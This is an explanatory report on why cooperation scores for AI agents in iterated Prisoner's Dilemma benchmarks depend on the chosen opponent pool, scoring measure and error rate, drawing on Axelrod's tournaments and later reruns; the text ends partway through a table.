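# Why cooperation benchmarks for AI agents depend on the opponent pool

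## What a cooperation score measures

A cooperation benchmark tests an AI agent in games with other agents and reports how it behaved, usually as a single number, either the share of its moves that were cooperative or the points it earned. The agent can be a few lines of code, or a large language model that reads the rules as text and answers with a move. Interest in these tests has grown as language-model agents have begun to act for people in negotiations and in sharing out common resources. Much of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small game that makes it easiest to see what the two numbers measure.

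### The game, the match and the tournament

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points (R, the reward). If both defect, each earns 1 (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator earns 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

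Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this conflict. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, 2R is 6 points and T + S is 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) says the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

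Playing many times matters. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma the same two players meet round after round and remember earlier moves, so a player can answer a defection with a defection and make exploitation costly. A match either lasts a fixed number of rounds or goes on after each round with a set chance, the continuation probability. Designers sometimes add noise as well, a small probability that an intended move comes out, or reaches the co-player, as its opposite. (A co-player is any other agent in the same game, friendly or not.)

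In a round-robin tournament every strategy plays a match against every other, and the organiser ranks them by points. The model for these contests is Robert Axelrod's *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Axelrod, a political scientist, asked experts in game theory to submit programs, and the winner was the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, as Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Five strategies will come up repeatedly:

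- **Always cooperate** and **Always defect** make the same move in every round, whatever the co-player does.
- **Tit for Tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move.
- **Grim** cooperates until the co-player defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. John Nash had already described it in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. In the Axelrod-Python library, the public collection of strategies that Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, its name is Grudger.
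- **Win-Stay Lose-Shift**, also known as Pavlov, starts by cooperating. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Its reputation dates from the evolutionary simulations that Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift...*

Tit for Tat, Grim and Win-Stay Lose-Shift all react to the co-player's moves, so how often they cooperate depends on whom they are playing.

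### The score as a weighted sum

Write u(a,b) for the points that agent a earns on average in a match against opponent b, and p(b) for the weight that opponent b carries in the final score, with the weights adding up to 1. The score of agent a is then

$$S(a) = \sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b)$$

The opponent pool is the set of opponents and their weights, and the match-up table is the full set of values u(a,b). In an ordinary round robin, all the weights are equal, so S(a) is a plain average. Replacing u(a,b) with the share of cooperative moves gives an average cooperation rate instead of an average payoff.

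Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) define a more general version in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*. They sum over the possible line-ups of other agents, a set of environments, and the seats the tested agent can occupy, with a separate weight for each. They state that the result depends on which agents and environments are included and how much weight each one gets.

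Researchers have to choose every term in a cooperation score. The most visible choice is the list of opponents, and they have often made it casually. Knight and colleagues complain that the creator of a new strategy often picks the opponents it faces. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) similarly complain, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, that typical results in the field rest on a small number of "somewhat arbitrarily selected strategies".

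Equal weights are still a choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, reports each model's average payoff over all match-ups and notes that this assumes a population spread evenly over the tested models. Self-play, in which an agent meets only copies of itself, is an extreme case because it puts all the weight on b = a. Two agents compared by self-play therefore face different pools, whereas cross-play, in which different agents meet, can give them the same one.

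The value of u(a,b) also depends on the noise level, the length of the match, and how much of the past the agents can see. In CoopEval's main repeated-play experiments, the continuation probability is 0.8, which gives five rounds on average, and agents see the last three rounds. The units of the payoffs can matter too, although multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged in theory. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, and the cooperation rate of one model, Grok 4.20, ranged from 27% to 91%.

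A designer with a particular deployment in mind may have good reasons for choosing a particular pool, so a score that depends on such choices need not be arbitrary. But S(a) is undefined until the choices are made, and a report that gives the score without them omits part of the measurement.

### Cooperation rate, own payoff, joint payoff

Reports of "cooperative performance" often conflate three quantities. The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative. The agent's own payoff is what it earns, and the joint payoff is what all the players earn together.

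In a single round, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff but raises the joint payoff. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 2 points if the co-player is cooperating (5 becomes 3) and 1 point if the co-player is defecting (1 becomes 0). The co-player gains 3 points in the first case and 4 in the second, so the joint payoff rises by 1 point against a cooperating co-player and by 3 against a defecting one. A benchmark that scores agents by joint payoff alone therefore gives an agent more credit for cooperating with co-players that exploit it than with co-players that cooperate back.

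An agent's cooperation rate can also be a poor guide to its own payoff in real play. In 10,000 ten-round games between copies of the same language model, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an agent cooperated and what it earned (−0.015, on a scale from −1 to 1). An agent's earnings correlated strongly with how much the *other* player cooperated (+0.916), and the pair's joint payoff correlated with how much both cooperated (+0.985). Han and colleagues use these figures only to check that their software scored the game correctly, and the figures don't show whether the models understood the game.

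Strong strategies can also cooperate at nearly the same rate but earn different scores. Glynatsi and colleagues report the two measures separately. In their sample tournament, the winner cooperated in 70.5% of its moves and earned a median of 2.97 points a round, while the fourth-place strategy cooperated in 70.6% and earned 2.86.

Which of these counts as "cooperative ability" is partly a matter of definition. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo favor payoff, and don't consider an agent socially intelligent if it is very sociable but performs badly. This is a reasonable way to define a skill but a poor way to define good conduct, since an agent can earn a lot by exploiting others.

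The cooperation rate is a fairly safe stand-in for the joint payoff in the two-player game with the payoffs above, because every extra cooperative move adds to the total. It can fail in other games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a language model play a game in which each copy starts with 40 units and may contribute some of them to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever the players have kept. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 reached the target in every game. The Grok groups contributed more but ended up with less, because they went on contributing after the pool had reached 120. Their players kept 5.0 units each on average, compared with 20.0 for the Gemini players.

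The same gap can appear in a whole population, because the rewards and punishments that induce cooperation reduce the payoffs of those who provide them. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) contains models in which cooperation is high while total welfare falls.

Adding up points to get a joint payoff assumes that a point is worth the same to each player. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, avoid that assumption by scoring a tested agent on the proportion of all agents in the scene, itself included, that play cooperatively. This fourth quantity is neither a cooperation rate nor a payoff in the sense used above. An agent's score depends partly on what its co-players do, which makes sense if the aim is to find agents that bring out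 cooperation in others.

### An example with ten-round matches

Take matches of ten rounds, no noise, and a pool that contains only two kinds of opponent, Always cooperate and Always defect. Against an unconditional cooperator, Tit for Tat cooperates in all ten rounds and earns 30 points. Against an unconditional defector it cooperates once, gets nothing, and then defects nine times for 1 point each. That is a cooperation rate of 10% and 9 points, while the defector takes 14. Working through the other strategies in the same way gives this match-up table:

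| Tested agent | Against Always cooperate: rate; own points; co-player's points | Against Always defect: rate; own points; co-player's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100%; 30; 30 | 100%; 0; 50 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 100%; 30; 30 | 50%; 5; 30 |
| Tit for Tat, Grim | 100%; 30; 30 | 10%; 9; 14 |
| Always defect | 0%; 50; 0 | 0%; 10; 10 |

In the table, only the weights change, so that cooperators make up 90%, 50% or 10% of the pool. Each cell gives the cooperation rate, then the agent's own points per match, then the joint points of both players.

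| Tested agent | 90% cooperators | 50% cooperators | 10% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100%; 27.0; 59.0 | 100%; 15.0; 55.0 | 100%; 3.0; 51.0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 95%; 27.5; 57.5 | 75%; 17.5; 47.5 | 55%; 7.5; 37.5 |
| Tit for Tat, Grim | 91%; 27.9; 56.3 | 55%; 19.5; 41.5 | 19%; 11.1; 26.7 |
| Always defect | 0%; 46.0; 47.0 | 0%; 30.0; 35.0 | 0%; 14.0; 23.0 |

The same Tit for Tat rule cooperates in 91%, 55% or 19% of its moves, depending on its opponents. A reader who saw the 91% and 19% figures in separate papers would probably think they described two very different agents. People's cooperation rates also depend on how they are matched with partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled.

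The always-cooperate strategy has the opposite problem. Its cooperation rate is 100% in every pool, so the rate carries no information about the pool, while its payoff falls from 27 points to 3.

In the table, Tit for Tat in the even pool and Win-Stay Lose-Shift in the pool of mostly defectors both cooperate 55% of the time, but Tit for Tat earns 19.5 points and Win-Stay Lose-Shift earns 7.5. Han and colleagues object to reporting a cooperation rate alone for a similar reason, since quite different decision rules can produce the same rate.

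The choice of measure affects the ranking more here than the choice of pool. Always cooperate ranks first and Always defect last in all three pools, whether the measure is cooperation rate or joint payoff. Ranking by own payoff exactly reverses the order in all three. Defection earns the highest own payoff because neither kind of opponent reacts to it, so it never lowers the defector's payoff later in the match.

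A pool this simple also hides differences between strategies. Tit for Tat and Grim share a row because they cooperate equally often against any mixture of these two opponents. Against an opponent that defects in the first round and cooperates ever after, Tit for Tat cooperates in nine rounds out of ten and Grim in only one. Scores also depend on match length. The 10% in the table is one round in ten, and over a hundred rounds it would be 1%.

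### Performance relative to a population

In describing how they score models, Tewolde and colleagues write that there is "no independent metric" of an agent's performance in games that are not purely competitive, and that one can only measure it relative to a population of agents.

The restriction to games that are not purely competitive matters because two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as two-person poker, have a natural standard that needs no population. An agent can be judged by its score against the opponent that is worst for it, and an agent that maximizes this score is guaranteed at least that much against any opponent. The same standard can be applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it isn't useful there. Over ten rounds, Always defect is guaranteed at least 10 points, Tit for Tat 9, and Always cooperate 0. Ranking agents by this score puts Always defect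 first and leaves out the 30 points that two copies of Tit for Tat would each earn when playing each other.

Changing the weights changes an agent's overall score but not the entries in the match-up table. If one agent does at least as well as another against every opponent in the pool, no weighting can put it behind. This is why the order by own payoff stayed fixed in the example while the gaps widened and narrowed. The order is no longer fixed once the pool includes an opponent that responds to the other agent's moves. Against Tit for Tat, Always defect earns 14 points in ten rounds and another Tit for Tat earns 30, so which of the two scores higher overall depends on how much weight each opponent carries.

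## How the choice of opponents decides the winner

The best-known evidence about which strategies do well in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma comes from Axelrod's first tournament and a larger one he ran soon afterwards. Tit for Tat won both, and researchers have since cited those wins as a reason to think it is a good strategy in general. Enough of the scores survive to check how much the wins depended on the other entries, and the first win depended mostly on two of them.

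### Two tournaments, one winner

For the first tournament, Axelrod collected 14 programs from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. He added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played a 200-round match against every program, including a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to get more stable averages. Two players who cooperate throughout a match earn 600 points each, and two who defect throughout earn 200 each. Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, averaged 504 points per match.

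Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it never defects first, except perhaps in the last move or two of a match. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

Axelrod then circulated the results of the first round and invited new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the second round, which drew 62 entries, for a field of 63 with Random included. The entrants ranged from professors to a ten-year-old hobbyist. They all had the analysis of the first round and knew that the others had it too. Anyone could submit Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. It averaged 434.73 points a match to the runner-up's 433.88, in matches where steady mutual cooperation was worth 453.

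Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. It answers an unprovoked defection at once, which discourages further defections. It punishes only once and then returns to cooperating, and a co-player can easily work out what it is doing. Niceness had the most support in the data. In the second tournament, fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

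Axelrod was more careful about this than many of the people who later repeated his findings. In his book, he proves that no strategy is best against every co-player if future rounds matter enough, and he makes an observation that undermines the first tournament's result.

### The kingmakers

The eight nice programs almost always cooperated with one another, so they scored nearly the same in those matches. Axelrod noticed that their ranking depended largely on how they did against two of the other seven programs. He called these two "kingmakers" because they largely determined the winner but did not do very well themselves.

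In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) identify the two programs as Graaskamp, which finished ninth, and Downing, which finished tenth, both named after their authors. The paper also reprints the full 15-by-15 match-up table. Its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol. Amnon's own program, written with William Stein, finished sixth in the tournament.

The table below is a new calculation from those printed scores. It adds up each nice program's points against the eight nice programs (including its own copy), the two kingmakers, and the remaining five.

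| Program | Against the eight nice programs | Against Graaskamp and Downing | Against the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 4,790 | 1,194 | 1,584 | 7,568 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 4,793 | 911 | 1,803 | 7,507 |
| Nydegger | 4,790 | 591 | 1,907 | 7,288 |
| Grofman | 4,789 | 685 | 1,763 | 7,237 |
| Shubik | 4,790 | 619 | 1,802 | 7,211 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 4,794 | 519 | 1,853 | 7,166 |
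| Friedman | 4,790 | 514 | 1,798 | 7,102 |
| Davis | 4,790 | 501 | 1,786 | 7,077 |

(One cell differs between printings. Grofman earns 289 points against an opponent called Feld in the 2015 table and 280 in Axelrod's book. The nine points don't change any result below.)

The eight nice programs' totals against nice opponents differ by at most five points. Tit for Tat's whole advantage comes from its games against Graaskamp and Downing, in which it earned 283 points more than Tideman and Chieruzzi did and at least 500 more than any other nice program. Against the other five opponents, it scored the lowest of the eight by a wide margin.

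Axelrod explains that Downing keeps running estimates of how often its co-player cooperates after Downing cooperates and how often it cooperates after Downing defects. If the two estimates are close, the co-player doesn't seem to be reacting, and Downing defects. If the co-player cooperates mainly in return for cooperation, Downing cooperates. Both estimates start at one half, so Downing begins by treating every co-player as unresponsive and defects on the first two moves. Two of the eight nice programs, Tit for Tat and Tideman and Chieruzzi, responded in a way that shifted Downing's estimates toward cooperation, and they ended with 597 and 601 points. The other six never recovered from the bad start. Nydegger scored 158, less than it would have scored from 200 rounds of mutual defection.

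Scores against Graaskamp then separated the two leaders. Graaskamp cooperated with Tit for Tat nearly throughout, and each earned 597 points, but the Tideman and Chieruzzi strategy scored only 310 against it.

Removing these opponents from the pool, and leaving every other score as it was, gives the following standings.

| Opponents removed | First place | Second place | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
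| None | Tit for Tat, 7,568 | Tideman and Chieruzzi, 7,507 | 1st |
| Graaskamp | Tideman and Chieruzzi, 7,197 | Tit for Tat, 6,971 | 2nd |
| Downing | Nydegger, 7,130 | Tit for Tat, 6,971 | 2nd |
| Both | Nydegger, 6,697 | Stein and Rapoport, 6,647 | 8th, 6,374 |

Three different programs can win, depending on which of two mediocre programs also compete. Without either of them, the most famous strategy in the literature finishes last among the nice programs.

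Tit for Tat outscored Tideman and Chieruzzi by 61 points overall and by 287 in games against Graaskamp, so reducing Graaskamp's weight by 22%, without removing it, is enough to reverse their order. Counting Random twice would also put Tideman and Chieruzzi ahead, by 8,080 points to 8,009. Random was in the field only because Axelrod put it there. Without it, Tit for Tat would have led by 193 points.

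Graaskamp and Downing are the two worst possible removals for Tit for Tat, and they were chosen after the results were known. Removing any one of the other twelve opponents leaves it in first place. But nobody could have known beforehand which two entries the first tournament's result depended on, and a slightly different set of invitations might have left out either of them.

### The lessons depend on the pool too

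The same table casts some doubt on the general advice, including the advice to forgive. The program called Friedman is the Grim strategy, which never forgives a defection. Against Random, Grim earned 598 points and Tit for Tat earned 441, because forgiving an unresponsive co-player wastes points. Over the five opponents in the "other five" column, Grim earned 214 more points than Tit for Tat. Forgiveness helped against Graaskamp and Downing, where Tit for Tat earned more than twice as much as Grim. A pool with more opponents like Random and fewer like Downing would have favored never forgiving.

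The advantage of nice programs also depends on the opponent pool. Each nice program got roughly two-thirds of its points from the eight nice opponents, and Axelrod says that nice programs did well largely because there were enough of them to raise one another's averages. If only the seven opponents that were not nice had counted, Downing would have come first with 3,067 points, Graaskamp second with 3,007, and Tit for Tat third with 2,778.

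Rapoport and colleagues make their own case by changing the format. They divide the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and send the winner of each group to a three-way final. Tit for Tat reaches the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but wins only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi win 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport 24.8%. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The finalists are nearly always nice programs, which score within a few points of 600 against each other, so small differences in how they play the last moves decide the final. It does show that Tit for Tat had no edge over the other good programs when it met only them. (By matches won instead of points, it would have finished last.)

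### From first to twenty-fourth

Axelrod found three programs that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, the sample program he had mailed to prospective contestants to show them the format. It defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, and it would have averaged 532 points to Tit for Tat's 504. Another was Downing with more optimistic starting estimates, which would have averaged 542. Axelrod concluded that even experts were not forgiving enough, and he said so in the report that went to the second round's entrants.

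The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats to the second tournament, where it came 24th. Both revised Downing entries finished in the bottom half.

The same program now faced different opponents. Some entrants had concluded from the report that their programs should be forgiving. Others expected forgiving opponents and wrote programs to exploit them. One of these, Tester, defects on the first move. If the other player ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates for two moves and then defects every other move. Because Tester never defects twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. It earns 3 points and 0 points in alternate rounds and ends with about 227. Tit for Tat retaliates on the second move, which makes Tester start cooperating, and ends with 452 points, one short of the 453 it would earn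 from mutual cooperation throughout.

Tester came 46th, so its result doesn't support exploitation any more than the result of Tit for Two Tats supports forgiveness. Another challenger, Tranquilizer, came 27th. It first builds up a run of mutual cooperation and then occasionally defects. Axelrod writes that the order of the nice programs depended largely on how they coped with such challengers, which means the second tournament also had kingmakers.

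The second tournament's entrants had studied the first, and some designed their programs around its winner, so the second result was not fully independent confirmation of the first. Axelrod allows that Tit for Tat may have benefited because other entrants anticipated it and designed their programs to do well with it. He had also sent most of the first tournament's entrants a description of a preliminary tournament in which Tit for Tat scored well. Glynatsi and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with the small number of entries.

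### Five opponents in place of 63

If a few opponents largely decide the order, it may be possible to do without most of the others. Axelrod tested this with a stepwise regression, which searches for a small set of variables that together predict an outcome. The outcome was a program's average score in the second tournament, and the variables were its scores against individual opponents. Five opponents were nearly enough:

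$$T = 120.0 + 0.202\,S_6 + 0.198\,S_{30} + 0.110\,S_{35} + 0.072\,S_{46} + 0.086\,S_{27}$$

T is the predicted tournament score, and each numbered S is the program's score against the opponent that finished in that place. Tester finished 46th, Tranquilizer 27th, and Revised State Transition 30th. Revised State Transition builds a simple statistical model of its co-player and uses it to choose its moves.

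The predictions correlate with the actual scores at 0.979, so the five opponents account for 96% of the variance (an R-squared of 0.958). Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament and got a nearly identical R-squared of 0.957 with the same five. Their figure looks slightly worse in the paper because they mislabel Axelrod's correlation of 0.979 as an R-squared.

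A benchmark of five well-chosen opponents can sort a field of 63 programs into strong and weak almost as well as the full round robin can. Knight and colleagues varied the number of opponents used as predictors and found little improvement after the fifth.

The first of several problems, though, is that the five don't reliably predict the winner. The formula's errors are usually under 10 points, which is small compared with the range of over 200 points between the highest and lowest scores. But the top five programs in the tournament are within 8 points of one another. The formula underestimates Tit for Tat's score by 13.3 points and the runner-up's by 13.4, and their actual scores were less than one point apart.

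Three of the five representatives are nice, and every nice entry earned exactly 453 points against each of them. The formula can therefore separate the nice programs at the top only by their scores against Tester and Tranquilizer. Tit for Two Tats scored 224.6 fewer points than Tit for Tat against Tester and 56.0 fewer against Tranquilizer. Multiplied by their coefficients, these differences account for 21 of the 27 points that separated the two programs overall.

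The regression also selected its five opponents after all the matches had finished, and it was fitted to the scores of the same 63 programs whose scores it predicts. The 2025 rerun uses those 63 programs again, so it doesn't show that the five would predict a new program's score. They might not, at least if the new program's designers knew which five to expect. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) evolved strategies against eight such representatives. Some of the evolved strategies beat Tit for Tat by learning to exploit one of the eight, but he thought this advantage would probably not carry over to other pools.

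Axelrod also used the five representatives to defend his result. He recalculated the second tournament six times, each time multiplying by five the contribution of one representative or of the part of the scores that the formula leaves unexplained. Tit for Tat won five of the six, which is a serious point in its favor because each change is large. It lost when Revised State Transition counted five times. The winner then was an entry by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the actual tournament. Leyland's entry cooperates at first and then tests how much defection its opponent will tolerate, and it had earned 90 points more than Tit for Tat against Revised State Transition.

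The scores in the reweighted tournaments correlate with the original scores at 0.82 or better, so the ranking mostly stays the same. But giving more weight to a single type of opponent moved one program from 49th to first, so whether the results count as robust depends on the question. Axelrod's exercise also could only reweight types of opponent that someone had already submitted.

### Rerunning the second tournament

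The code that ran the second tournament is lost, but the 63 programs survive in Fortran. Knight and colleagues got them working again and connected them to the Axelrod-Python library. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times, using the original match lengths.

Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, known by its file name k42r, won about 31%, and seven others shared the rest. The pool is the same in every run, so these differences come from the random moves some programs make, not from the choice of opponents. The published result was a single run, which Tit for Tat, the most likely winner, won.

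The original runner-up, Danny Champion's entry, fared worse, dropping to 12th after finishing less than a point behind Tit for Tat in the published results. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in its code that could carry a counter's value over from one match to the next. They can't tell whether the bug affected the original scores.

In the rerun, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues conclude that the field was especially favorable to Tit for Tat. That seems right, because a strategy that copies its opponent's last move will do well where most opponents tend to cooperate and the few others stop defecting when punished.

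### Adding newcomers

Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 other strategies from the library and added every possible combination of one, two, three or four of them to the original 63, which makes nearly 79 million tournaments.

| Newcomers added | Tit for Tat wins | k42r wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
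| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The first row is better read as a loss for Tit for Tat, although the paper describes it as a substantial increase in its chances. That description is misleading if the comparison is with the 63% above, which counts lucky and unlucky runs of one fixed pool. The figures in this table count different pools, using scores averaged over 250 repetitions to remove most of the luck. With luck averaged out and no newcomers, Tit for Tat should win, since it has the highest mean score in the rerun. Of the 209 possible newcomers, 177 leave Tit for Tat in first place, 31 make k42r the winner, and one makes another original entry the winner. None of the 209 wins the tournament itself, so about one in seven is a kingmaker, a newcomer that changes the winner without winning.

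Tit for Tat's share rises from 60.8% to 75.4% in the last row, although the first three rows suggest that a fourth newcomer should lower it again. Knight and colleagues don't explain the rise, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that row.

Still, the table supports the main argument for Tit for Tat, that it is hard to displace from first place while the original entries make up most of the field. Even with three newcomers, it wins more often than all its rivals combined. Three newcomers among 66 programs are a small change to the pool, but removing just one program changed the winner in the first tournament, so the larger field did make the result somewhat more stable.

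Adding opponents chosen for their quality is a harder test of the original ranking. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a small tournament built around zero-determinant strategies, a family of rules that can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' scores. When Knight and colleagues add all the strategies from that tournament to the original 63, the original entries are still the large majority, but Tit for Tat falls to fourth. A generous zero-determinant strategy comes first with 2.834 points a round, k42r is second with 2.825, Generous Tit for Tat, which lets about a third of defections go unpunished, is third, and Tit for Tat scores 2.812. The new opponents therefore also reverse the order of the two best original entries. The margins are thin, and Knight and colleagues reasonably call the changes in rank modest, but a benchmark that publishes only the winner would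 report a different one.

Cooperation rates also change with the opponents. Tit for Tat cooperates in 92% of its moves against the original field, 89% against the combined field, and 73% in Stewart and Plotkin's own tournament.

### A field of 272

In their largest tournament, Knight and colleagues combined all 209 library strategies with all 63 original entries. The original entries made up less than a quarter of the field, and the best of them, k42r, finished 16th, ahead of Tit for Tat.

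It is possible to say something about why. In its normal state k42r plays much like Tit for Tat, but it has extra routines for getting out of mutual defection and out of the back-and-forth in which two players take turns retaliating. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the co-player has cooperated, and switches to defecting if the co-player looks random or hostile. Against the friendly field of the second tournament, this machinery seldom had much to do. In a more varied field it is useful, and it avoids the kind of loss that Tit for Tat suffered against Random in the first tournament. (It also finishes ahead of Tit for Tat when Knight and colleagues let moves go wrong by accident.)

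Eleven of the top thirteen strategies were trained by a computer rather than designed by hand. The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, averages 2.802 points a round and cooperates in 76% of its moves. The leading strategies cooperate with one another but appear to exploit weaker ones, contrary to what Axelrod's advice would suggest. Knight and colleagues think other principles fit the leading strategies better, including being slightly envious and adjusting to how cooperative the field is.

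The way these strategies were trained is a reason for caution about replacing the old advice with the new. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes using collections of strategies from the Axelrod library to train new ones specifically to win such tournaments. More than three-quarters of the 272 opponents come from that same library. This gives the trained strategies an advantage, much as Tit for Tat had one in a field full of programs written with it in mind.

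Adding the 63 original entries to the library's field afterwards gives a partial check on whether the rankings depend on the opponents. The top two trained strategies keep their places, so their lead doesn't depend on the library opponents alone. Omega TFT, a hand-written variant of Tit for Tat that was 12th among the library strategies, moves up to third.

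## How mistakes change which agents cooperate

In nearly all the tournaments described so far, a program that chose to cooperate did cooperate, and its opponent saw it cooperate. Agents in real use can't count on this, because payments fail and messages get lost. Unlike a change in the opponent pool, these mistakes alter the match-up table itself, and some entries change a lot even when mistakes are very rare.

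### One accidental defection

Suppose two copies of Tit for Tat, A and B, have been cooperating, and in round 10 A defects by mistake.

| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 10 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 11 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 12 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 13 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 11, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap moves in round 12 and in every round after that, because each copies the other's previous move. This error echo lowers each player's average from 3 points a round to 2.5.

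Only another mistake can end the echo between two Tit for Tat players. In every round of the echo, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation resumes. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both players keep defecting until a third mistake starts the echo again.

The two ways out of the echo are equally likely, and mistakes end mutual cooperation exactly as fast as they end mutual defection. In the long run, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each player averages

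$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4} = \frac{3+0+5+1}{4} = 2.25$$

Two players who toss a coin for every move earn the same. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) derives the equal split for any error probability between 0 and 1. The probability doesn't affect the split because rarer mistakes lengthen every phase in the same proportion.

Scores can take many rounds to approach their long-run average, though. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a formula for matches that have a fixed probability of ending after each round. With a 1% error rate, it yields 2.96 points a round for matches that average five rounds and 2.42 for matches that average 200. So a benchmark with short matches and rare errors may never detect the problem.

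### Two repairs

Generous Tit for Tat differs from Tit for Tat in one respect. After a defection by the co-player, it still cooperates with some probability g. More forgiveness ends echoes sooner but also makes defecting against it more profitable, so the usual choice is the highest value at which defection doesn't pay:

$$g = \min\left(1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right)$$

The first term covers a player who defects once and then cooperates again, gaining T − R immediately and then losing R − S to retaliation with probability 1 − g. The second covers a constant defector, who earns T when forgiven and P otherwise, and who must not average more than R. At the standard payoffs, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is 1/3.

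Generous Tit for Tat forgives a defection one time in three, so a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. When 1% of moves go wrong, two copies of the strategy average about 2.97 points a round in long matches. But a constant defector earns 2.33 points a round against it, compared with 1 against Tit for Tat.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers from mistakes without any randomness. Suppose two copies, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake. A earns 5 and so defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the error. With a 1% error rate, two copies average 2.95 points per round.

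Win-Stay Lose-Shift has a serious weakness against constant defectors. It earns only 0 or 1 in each round, so it keeps switching between cooperation and defection. The defector earns 5 and 1 alternately, for an average of (T + P)/2 = 3, the same as the reward for mutual cooperation. With 1% errors, the defector does slightly better against Win-Stay Lose-Shift (2.99) than a second copy of Win-Stay Lose-Shift does (2.95), because the two copies lose points while restoring cooperation after an error.

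The repair also requires both players to move at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a version in which players take turns. In that version, two players fail to correct errors if both use Win-Stay Lose-Shift or both use Tit for Tat. A pair with one of each does correct them, but not when moves are simultaneous. Many conversations and negotiations between agents go turn by turn, so results from simultaneous play may not apply to them.

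### The match-up table with mistakes

The table below gives the row agent's points per round in very long matches, first with no mistakes and then with a 1% chance of a mistake on each move. The second figure was newly calculated for this report using the formulas of You and colleagues with the standard payoffs.

| | Against Always cooperate | Against Always defect | Against Tit for Tat | Against Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
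|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 → 2.99 | 0 → 0.04 | 3 → 2.96 | 3 → 1.52 |
| Always defect | 5 → 4.94 | 1 → 1.03 | 1 → 1.07 | 3 → 2.99 |
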